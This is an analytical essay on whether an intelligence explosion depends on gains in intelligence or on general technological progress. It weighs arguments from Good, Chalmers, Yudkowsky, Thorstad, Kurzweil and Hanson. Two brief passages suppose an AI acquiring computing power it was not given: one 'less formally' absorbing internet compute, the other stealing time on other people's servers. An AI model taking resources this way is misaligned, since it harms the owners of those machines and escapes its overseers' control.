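# Whether an intelligence explosion depends on advances in intelligence or on technology in general

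## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback in which greater intelligence speeds the creation of still greater intelligence, so that years of progress take months or less. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965, thinking of machines that could design better machines than people can. If the process happens at all, its usual end point is a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all fields. People disagree about whether such an explosion is possible, and those who think it is disagree about what would set it off and what else would have to keep working while it happened.

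### Three separate claims

Writers on the subject often make three claims in one breath:

- The cause claim: an advance in intelligence would set off the explosion, and technological progress in general would not.
- The stall claim: the explosion could happen even if technology other than AI had stopped advancing.
- The route claim: AI is the most probable way to an explosion.

The stall claim is only about what is possible. The cause and route claims are conditional, so someone who thinks the chance of any explosion is one in a hundred can accept both. The route claim is also comparative. If AI had a 4% chance of leading to an explosion and no other route had more than a 1% chance, the route claim would be true, but an explosion would still be unlikely.

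The cause claim can be true even when the stall claim is false. In a hypothetical laboratory, AI systems do AI research better than the staff, and each generation designs a better successor, but every successor needs a new kind of chip, which in turn needs new factory equipment. The cause claim is true here because an advance in intelligence starts the runaway. The stall claim is false because the loop stops as soon as the equipment makers stop improving their equipment.

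Suppose that AI research stalls permanently, but geneticists learn to raise children who become far more capable scientists, and these scientists improve the method. The cause claim would still be true, but the route claim would be false. Or suppose that chips, energy, sensors and robots all get cheaper together, each speeding up the others, until self-improving machines emerge almost as a by-product. AI would then be the route, but general progress would be the cause.

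The stall claim can hold even where the cause claim fails. Perhaps a brilliant enough programmer could start an intelligence explosion on existing machines even if manufacturing stood still, but nobody will actually find the right program until general progress has made the search easy.

### The word "singularity"

Many older writings use the term "technological singularity", which has long been ambiguous. People have used it to mean an intelligence explosion, runaway technological change in general, or a point beyond which nobody can predict the future. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Stan Ulam's paraphrase of a remark by his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, that ever accelerating progress seemed to approach some "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had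 normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then called the Singularity Institute), sorted the discussion into three schools in an essay, giving each a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim (MIRI, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
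|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, while people's intuitions expect only as much change as they have already seen | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can say with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Human brains produced all progress so far; technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind | To know what a smarter mind would do, one would have to be as smart, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
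| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | The loop runs away and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

The strong claim of Yudkowsky's school requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, a threshold he took from nuclear fission. At an average of 0.9, the process dies out after about ten improvements in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). At 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred, and the rounds keep growing. The core claim is only that there is a loop, so it can hold whether the average is above or below one.

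Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) to 2099, past the arrival of AI smarter than humans. This contradicts the event horizon school, because it predicts what minds smarter than the forecaster's will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school, because progress should outpace the old curve once the designers think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools also contradict each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. If the future after smarter minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable, nobody is entitled to predict that those minds will quickly become superintelligent.

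Belonging to the intelligence explosion school more or less commits someone to the cause claim, but not to the route claim. Yudkowsky, for example, illustrated the loop with people whose brains are linked to computers and who use their improved intelligence to design the next generation of links.

### The narrow definition, and what definitions can smuggle in

The Singularity Institute used "singularity" in a narrower sense, to mean "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". The phrase opens *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a blog's copy of what appears to be the institute's introductory page. The definition requires neither acceleration nor feedback. The institute expected one improvement to lead to others, but held that a single mind significantly beyond the humanly possible level would already be a singularity.

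Yudkowsky has also written that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. This makes sense under the narrow definition, because Moore's law describes the steady progress that engineers of ordinary human intelligence make with silicon, while his subject is what happens when something exceeds that level of intelligence. The remark doesn't mean that hardware is irrelevant, and the institute's page has a good deal about fast chips.

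A definition can settle one of the three claims by accident. If the singularity is defined as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, an advance in intelligence must cause it, and the cause claim is true only by definition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a later text, does the same for the route claim. It defines the explosion as a machine surpassing people at designing AI and then improving itself until it is a superintelligence. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to better AI systems, which then contribute more. Under the FAQ's definition, no route without AI can exist, and drugs, genes or brain implants can at most make the explosion happen sooner.

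Neither result is evidence about the world. It is safer to define the explosion by the feedback, whatever kind of mind takes part in it. The claim about what causes the explosion then becomes a real question of whether the feedback is started and sustained by better minds or by a general fall in the cost of everything, including minds.

### The routes on Vinge's list

In 1993 Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce superhuman intelligence:

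- Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological means of improving the natural human intellect.

He thought that all the routes except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, and he based his forecast on the hardware trend, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His list omits whole brain emulation, which the Singularity Institute included. Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does.

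By July 2010, when he gave the talk *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) had added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, to his list of routes and no longer gave biology a separate heading. He called the breadth of the list one of the strongest arguments that the singularity is likely. That breadth is a reasonable argument that some route will work, but it counts slightly against the route claim, since every plausible alternative makes AI less likely to be the route. Vinge had also written in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route to superhumanity than pure AI. Vinge, who did more than any other writer to spread the word "singularity", therefore held the cause claim but gave a reason to doubt the route claim.

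### What counts as a cognitive advance

A cognitive advance is a gain in how well, how fast or in how many copies minds can think, rather than in materials, energy, transport or manufacturing. These three kinds of gain come from the three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, adds the condition that it be at least as fast as a typical human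 mind.

These gains help with different kinds of work. In an example from the reading group, a person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. More people help when research splits into independent parts, but speed is needed for a long chain of steps in which each can't start until the previous one is finished.

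Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The Singularity Institute also ranked speed well below quality, though it considered the possible differences in speed too large to ignore. With a millionfold speed-up, a subjective year would take 31 seconds. (MIRI later wrote that an emulated brain at that speed would do more than 31 years of thinking per second, but that would require a billionfold speed-up. A millionfold speed-up gives about eleven and a half days.) Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For example, a researcher of ordinary ability who thought fast enough might work out how to build a better mind.

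The cause claim also depends on how large a gain must be to count as an advance in intelligence. Vinge counted every improvement in people's access to information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. By that standard the printing press and the telephone were cognitive advances, general progress includes many others, and the cause claim is almost certainly true. Bostrom's standard for the collective form of superintelligence is far higher. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, describes it as requiring that the system's performance across many very general domains vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system. A usable standard for the cause claim probably lies between the two, and the natural test is whether the gain noticeably speeds up the making of better minds.

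A faster chip is hard to classify. It is an advance in materials and manufacturing whatever it is used for, but an AI system running on it also thinks faster, and more such chips let more copies think at once. A human brain gets no comparable benefit, because nobody can move it onto better hardware. The clearest approach is to count making the chip as other technology and the extra thinking it allows as a cognitive advance. A loop in which AI systems design better chips and then run on them would therefore fit the cause claim. It would not support the stall claim, which assumes that technologies such as chipmaking have stopped advancing.

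### What "stalled" means

There are at least three ways for other technology to stop advancing, and they ask very different things of an explosion.

In the mildest version, nobody outside AI invents a better chip, battery or machine tool, but factories keep producing existing designs and anyone with money can build another data centre. Compute, the computing power available to train AI systems, run them and test ideas on them, still grows, but better designs no longer make it cheaper.

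A stricter stall also freezes the stock of machines, so factories only replace those that break. An intelligence explosion under these conditions would have to be a software intelligence explosion, driven only by better algorithms, data and training methods. Even then, a single AI project might grow by taking a larger share of the existing machines. The Singularity Institute's *What is the Singularity?* suggests that the first AI might soon buy, rent or less formally absorb a substantial part of the computing power on the internet, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times the amount used to make it. Fixing the world's stock of machines is therefore a weaker restriction than fixing the laboratory's, and only the second isolates what software can do alone.

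The harshest stall is decay, in which chips burn out, power stations fail, and nobody replaces them. Whether an explosion is possible then depends heavily on how fast it is, because it has to finish before too much hardware fails. If a fifth of the surviving chips failed each year, an explosion that took six months would lose about a tenth of its chips, and one that took ten years would lose almost nine tenths.

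In all of these cases, it matters when the stall begins. In 1993 Vinge described a stall that would come too early for an explosion to happen. A minority of researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, the hardware of the time might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress could then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work, and leave the world with very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". Vinge thought this would look like a golden age but would also be an end of progress. By 2010 he judged that hardware was still on track. The stall claim is much more plausible if the stall begins after AI systems can do AI research. The claim also covers only the period of the explosion itself. It would still be true if a superintelligence restarted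 progress in the rest of technology afterwards, as it might well do.

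## The case that greater intelligence is the specific cause

The cause claim goes back to a few sentences by Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of the paper is about how a machine could represent meaning and retrieve information. The argument for an explosion is very short, and it has a gap. In numbered steps, with the gap filled by step 4, it goes like this:

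1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine could design a better one still, and the gains would not dwindle to nothing along the way.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

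Good went directly from step 3 to step 5, using the word "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) pointed out in *The Singularity* that part of step 4 follows from what Good wrote. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

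This gives an endless series of improvements, but not necessarily an explosion. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the machines improve forever but never get 22% above their starting level. Good did not prove that each gain is large enough to produce another of similar size.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. It did not, but his argument does not depend on the date. He also called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge included this condition when he quoted the passage in 1993, but many later quotations omit it.

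### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguished three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will come soon after AI, and that AI++ will come soon after AI+. He allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after". He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them.

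Chalmers based the premise that there will be AI mainly on the idea that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. This premise matters least to the claim that greater intelligence is the specific cause, because it only establishes the starting point of the process.

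Chalmers thought that getting from AI to AI+ requires an extendible method, meaning one that is easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since doing it better does not produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is just a more accurate copy of the same person. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution all look extendible. If the first AI did come from a non-extendible method such as emulation, Chalmers expected it to help researchers find an extendible one.

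Chalmers filled the gap in Good's argument, the step from AI+ to AI++, with what he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The thesis therefore rules out gains that shrink with each generation, such as 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers's argument requires the thesis to hold only within one class of systems that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

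Chalmers also gave a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. If programmers can build systems that program better than they do, and those systems can build better ones in turn, then programming ability explodes. Other abilities explode too, to the extent that they correlate with it. How far they correlate is an open question, and Chalmers gave wisdom as an example of something that might lag behind. In this version, the specific cause of an explosion could be much narrower than intelligence in general.

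### Speed is a separate matter

Chalmers did not count greater speed as greater intelligence, and he held that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent. In a speed explosion, AI systems design the chips they run on. If each doubling of processing speed takes them two years of their own working time, the first takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would stop the process sooner, but perhaps only far above human speed.

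Designers could get faster in this way without having any better ideas. Each generation could also be 10% more intelligent than the last and still take two years to build its successor. A hundredfold gain would then take 49 generations, or 98 years. That would be a singularity in Chalmers's sense, which requires only the recursive mechanism, but it would not compress years of progress into months. If each generation were also twice as fast as the last, the 49 generations would take just under four years.

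In this example, intelligence determines how far the process goes, but nearly all of the suddenness comes from faster chips. Chalmers's own case for "soon after" in the last premise also relies on AI+ systems running on hardware much faster than a brain. Anyone arguing that better thinking alone would cause a sudden explosion needs another reason for the generations to get shorter. The obvious one is that more intelligent designers finish sooner, but Chalmers's thesis is about how good their designs are, not how long they take.

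Speed and numbers might also make up for a shortage of better ideas. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if human thinking is already close to the best possible, he argued, such a being would be many levels beyond us.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

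In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the proportionality thesis into a question about the size of the return on cognitive reinvestment. Cognitive reinvestment means using the results of thinking to get more or better thinking, for example by writing better algorithms or building faster computers. The return is the additional thinking power gained.

He went back to the comparison with nuclear fission, this time using the first artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A chain reaction grows only if k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, exceeds one. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron level rose each time and then levelled off. But once k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

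About 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile appeared late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace of growth therefore depends on how quickly the returns arrive as well as how large they are. An AI that rewrites its own software, or that buys or steals time on other people's servers, can use the gain almost at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait for it to be built.

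Yudkowsky said that he intended no argument by analogy, only a simple process to start from. He laid out three possibilities for AI:

- In a "fizzle", k is below one. Perhaps ever larger investments of computing power buy only small, steady gains, so that returns grow as the logarithm of the work put in. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work would return about 6.91 units, and reinvesting those would raise the return by less than 0.01.
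- In a "combustion", k is slightly above one, as it has been for the world economy. AI gradually raises the growth rate, and no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
- In an "explosion", k is well above one for the returns that arrive quickly.

His main evidence for the third possibility came from human evolution. If better minds became exponentially harder to make, natural selection should have needed far longer for each successive improvement. Yet going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans also have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex, and in many important ways they get more than four times the practical benefit.

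This is evidence about how hard it is to improve a brain. It bears only indirectly on feedback, because producing cleverer apes did not make natural selection any better at improving brains. Evolutionary time is also a rough measure of how much selection took place. Yudkowsky called the comparison of intervals incredibly oversimplified, and worried that *Homo erectus* makes a convenient milestone only because it is distant enough to have its own species name. A rival explanation attributes much of human success to accumulated culture, and holds that better brains helped less than it seems. Still, if the curve near the human level were as steep as the fizzle requires, the pattern of intervals would be surprising.

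Yudkowsky also pointed out that people developed agriculture, science and computers with essentially the same kind of brain. They reinvested in tools and knowledge but could not make their neurons faster or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected its growth to be well above the human record. That conclusion holds only if these changes yield large gains, and his own evidence on this is mixed. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in rating. But better algorithms helped Deep Rybka 3 reach a rating about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue with roughly a fifth of the computing power. He concluded that no single law of growth covers all the cases, and that researchers should try to model the returns on each kind of investment.

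### Why he separated it from an economic speed-up

Yudkowsky argued that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general speed-up of the economy or technology. His example was a model by Hanson in which computers running emulated human brains can do skilled labour, which makes the world economy double in a matter of months. But the model contains no agent smarter than existing people, and it does not cover whether such an agent could invent an even smarter one.

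Yudkowsky once told Ray Kurzweil in person that he objected to extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. He was treating the technological trend as the basic fact and intelligence as whatever was needed to sustain it. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because engineers produce Moore's law.

His point shows only that the rate of progress depends at least partly on the engineers' minds. He noted that faster minds may also need faster instruments and manipulators.

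### What a printing press cannot do

Earlier technologies also created feedback loops. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books written in Europe rose faster than exponentially, and printed books spread knowledge that people could use to build better presses. Computers also helped engineers design later computers. Yudkowsky mentioned a processor with more than two billion transistors, which engineers could not have designed without computers. If any such feedback loop were enough, Good's argument would seem to apply to printing presses and ordinary computers as well.

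Chalmers reported a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is better at teaching than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects a teaching explosion, and Chalmers's diagnosis was that it is unclear whether anyone can train a superteacher, and that the pupils' brains may limit what each generation can gain. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't be what makes an intelligence explosion plausible.

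A better answer is that intelligence can replace researchers, whereas presses and design software only assist them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They grant that better chips power better chip design tools, but argue that AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it can take over. As AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the process.

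The most a project can speed up depends on the share of the work that software does. If software does half of the work and people do the rest one step at a time, even infinitely fast software can only double the project's speed. The limit is tenfold if software does 90% and a hundredfold if it does 99%. The limit from human labour disappears only when no human step is left. A faster printing press soon stops speeding up the development of better presses, because people still do all the thinking that goes into them.

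Replacing human researchers with AI would also increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. If research were fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

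So far the replacement is partial. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems autonomously completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete, and that the productivity gains are still below the level an intelligence explosion requires.

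The reply distinguishes minds from printing presses, but it doesn't require minds to become more intelligent. Emulated researchers of ordinary ability could also replace human researchers, and more copies would mean more research. This fits the claim that greater intelligence is the specific cause if extra copies count as a cognitive advance, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that each generation must be more intelligent than the last.

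### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. But he rejects the claim that AI's intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often ends early. A 1960 model, for example, extrapolated world population growth to infinity by 2026, but forecasters now expect the population to level off.

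That burden is heavy for someone who predicts that AI will grow to surpass human intelligence by as much as humans surpass mice. It is lighter for Chan and colleagues, who define an intelligence explosion only as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Chalmers needed growth to last for many generations, though not forever, and Thorstad's criticism is most effective on this point.

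Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by saying that a 10% gain in ability would probably bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He also argued that the small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that the Turing example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that the thesis keeps holding through a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence need not bring greater design ability.

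Chalmers's version based on a self-amplifying ability avoids the second problem by replacing intelligence with design ability throughout. Thorstad anticipates this and replies that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and that the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small. His reply seems right, and it leaves the thesis with very little direct support. Chalmers had already conceded in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument for the thesis. He called it the key issue and was disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

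Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because of the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI doesn't remove the difficulty. Chan and colleagues accept this tendency but reply that the research workforce would grow as a result of its own discoveries. If each discovery adds enough researchers, progress can accelerate even though the next discovery is harder. They cite estimates suggesting that this condition is met, with substantial uncertainty. This answers the claim that harder problems must slow everything down, but it doesn't guarantee that discoveries will keep adding enough researchers over many rounds. Chan and colleagues themselves say that acceleration lasts only as long as they do.

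**Bottlenecks and physical limits.** Thorstad argues that one component that resists improvement can hold back the whole process, and that mines, factories and power stations will not become thousands of times more efficient overnight. If nine-tenths of an algorithm gets faster and the rest does not, he points out, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky had earlier answered part of this by noting that an intelligent agent looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down, whereas a heap of uranium does not try to push a control rod back out. This is a reason to expect that some bottlenecks will be overcome, but it does not show that all of them will be. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on specific bottlenecks mixed or missing. A tenfold limit is also less restrictive than it sounds, since it would still allow three years of progress in less than four months.

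Chalmers agreed that the laws of physics set limits but saw little reason to think that human minds are close to those limits. Yudkowsky noted that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and estimated that thinking could become at least a million times faster. Neither point addresses Thorstad's worry that growth might slow long before it reaches the final limit, while engineers look for a way past the nearest one.

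Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million. Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research that found exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence grows that slowly with its inputs, exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

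This is a strong objection to predicting an explosion from a hardware trend, but a weaker one to the feedback argument, because the result depends on the scale. On chess's Elo scale, a fixed difference in rating corresponds to a fixed probability of winning, whatever the players' level, so a linear rise means repeatedly beating one's former self by the same margin. Chalmers had admitted that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. The feedback argument depends on whether a gain, on any scale, speeds up the next round of research, and chess ratings do not measure that.

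In his 2014 book, Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence improves as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. Suppose that effort rises in proportion to intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate is proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. To motivate the second case, Bostrom supposed that capacity had been doubling every 18 months or so with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that research effort on chips increased enormously over that period, and that chip capacity is not intelligence anyway. His objection is persuasive, and the historical trend gives no reason to expect the second case. The objection doesn't affect Chalmers's slower version of the argument, which doesn't assume that improvements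 become easier.

### If every premise is true

If all of Chalmers's premises are true, including the proportionality thesis, then absent defeaters, a series of increasingly intelligent designers will produce superintelligence. This establishes a conditional form of the claim that greater intelligence is the cause. As long as the world around it keeps functioning, a mind slightly better than ours at designing minds would be enough to start the process.

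Chalmers's argument leaves open whether something other than greater intelligence could start an intelligence explosion. It begins once there is an AI+, which could have come about almost entirely through general progress in chips, data and energy. The argument also doesn't settle the stall claim. Chalmers listed resource limitations among the defeaters, so "absent defeaters" already assumes that the designers can get the materials, energy and machines they need.

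The route claim gets no direct support either. Chalmers expected non-biological systems to overtake enhanced brains eventually, but he allowed that brain enhancement could be the first stage of an explosion. He also counted people with computational brain implants as AI+ if they were intelligent enough, so "there will be AI+" is a broader prediction than it sounds.

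## The case that general progress is the cause

Building an AI that designs better AI requires fast chips, plenty of electricity and data, and decades of computer science. Some writers conclude that the runaway growth happens in technology, the economy or culture as a whole, and that smarter machines are one part of it.

### The law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that both speed up exponentially, for two reasons. Each stage produces the tools that create the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. And as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.

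Progress in a single technology follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the technology reaches its limits. Kurzweil argues that exponential growth continues because a new approach takes over when the old one levels off. In computing he counts five approaches: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law describes only the fifth approach. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

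His mathematical model relates the computing power that a unit of money buys, *V*, to the knowledge of how to build computers, *W*. *V* is proportional to *W*, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. So d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers, *N*, also grows exponentially, then d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*, and the growth rate of *W* itself grows exponentially. (The final formula Kurzweil prints is slower than this, because it has *t*² in the exponent.)

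In these equations, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, and no term represents who or what does the research. The model is therefore consistent both with the view that tools improve tools and with the view that computers will do the research themselves.

For the law to be about technology in general, it has to hold outside computing. Kurzweil cites DNA sequencing, data storage, communications, the number of internet hosts and the shrinking size of devices. In 1990, for example, biochemists had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the human genome, yet the genome project still finished on its fifteen-year schedule. He also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (He seems to credit each decade with the rate reached at its end. Smooth doubling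 gives about 15,000.)

Kurzweil's evidence for the overall rate of progress is much weaker than his evidence for computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web on logarithmic axes, with the time before the present on one axis and the time to the next milestone on the other. The points fall close to a straight line, even when he combines fifteen lists of milestones from different sources. But people know the recent past in more detail than the distant past, and anyone who lists events more densely towards the present will get much the same line. Combining the lists doesn't remove this bias, because their compilers all lived at about the same time.

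### Where AI fits in, and how the forecasts stand

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the Singularity would result from "manifold intertwined technological revolutions", not from computation alone. AI itself would depend on several of them. Cheaper computing would supply the hardware, and better brain scanners would let researchers copy the brain's design, which he considered the most compelling way to get the software.

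But intelligence has a larger role in Kurzweil's answer to whether progress can keep speeding up. He agrees that unenhanced humans could not keep up. So he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who do a millennium's work in a year and use some of it to make themselves still more intelligent, as in Good's loop. In his account, general progress leads to superhuman minds, but the fastest progress depends on those minds. He differs from the intelligence explosion school mainly about what starts the process and whether the old trends continue smoothly through it.

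Because Kurzweil attached dates to his predictions, people can check some of them:

| Forecast | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers match his estimate for one brain (2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second) | 2010 | Happened around 2012 |
| $1,000 buys the same computing power | 2023 | Missed, by a factor of at least ten |
| Computers read documents and understand them | Second decade of the century | Language models do much of this, and came at about the end of that decade |
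| Drugs let people eat as much as they like without gaining weight | 2010 to 2015 | Missed; later obesity drugs work largely by reducing appetite |
| Devices make almost any product from cheap raw materials | 2020s | Nothing close so far |
| Computers pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation | 2029 | Not yet due |
| The Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

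The delays in hardware are only weak evidence against the law, since Kurzweil had allowed for errors of a few years. The failed forecasts in medicine and manufacturing are stronger evidence against it, because the law is supposed to cover those fields too. His forecast about reading was fairly accurate, but the software came mostly from training neural networks on text. He had listed that method but favoured copying the brain.

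He told Science Friday in 2024 that he still stands by the last two dates, but his 2029 forecast has a weaker and a stronger version. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his claims, he has repeatedly predicted that AI will do everything any human can by 2029, which is much harder than passing a conversation test.

Kurzweil sometimes states the law more narrowly. In the wording Business Insider quotes, it covers only "fundamental measures of information technology". This version is easier to defend, but it gives little support to the idea that all of technology is accelerating together.

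### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson starts from the size of the world economy instead of from particular technologies. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides human history into three eras, each with a fairly steady rate of growth:

- Foragers grew in number from about 10,000 to 4 million over roughly two million years, which means one doubling every quarter of a million years.
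- Farming communities doubled every 900 years.
- World output has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution took hold.

Farming was therefore some 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. Each changeover also took much less time than one doubling had taken in the previous era. If another mode arrives with a similar speed-up, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson's article has a week to a month, which doesn't match his own ratios.)

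His other estimates vary widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson expected that within 50 years or so the economy might start doubling every one month to four years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he wrote that the history "weakly suggests" a much faster growth mode within a century. That caution is appropriate, because he is extrapolating from only two transitions.

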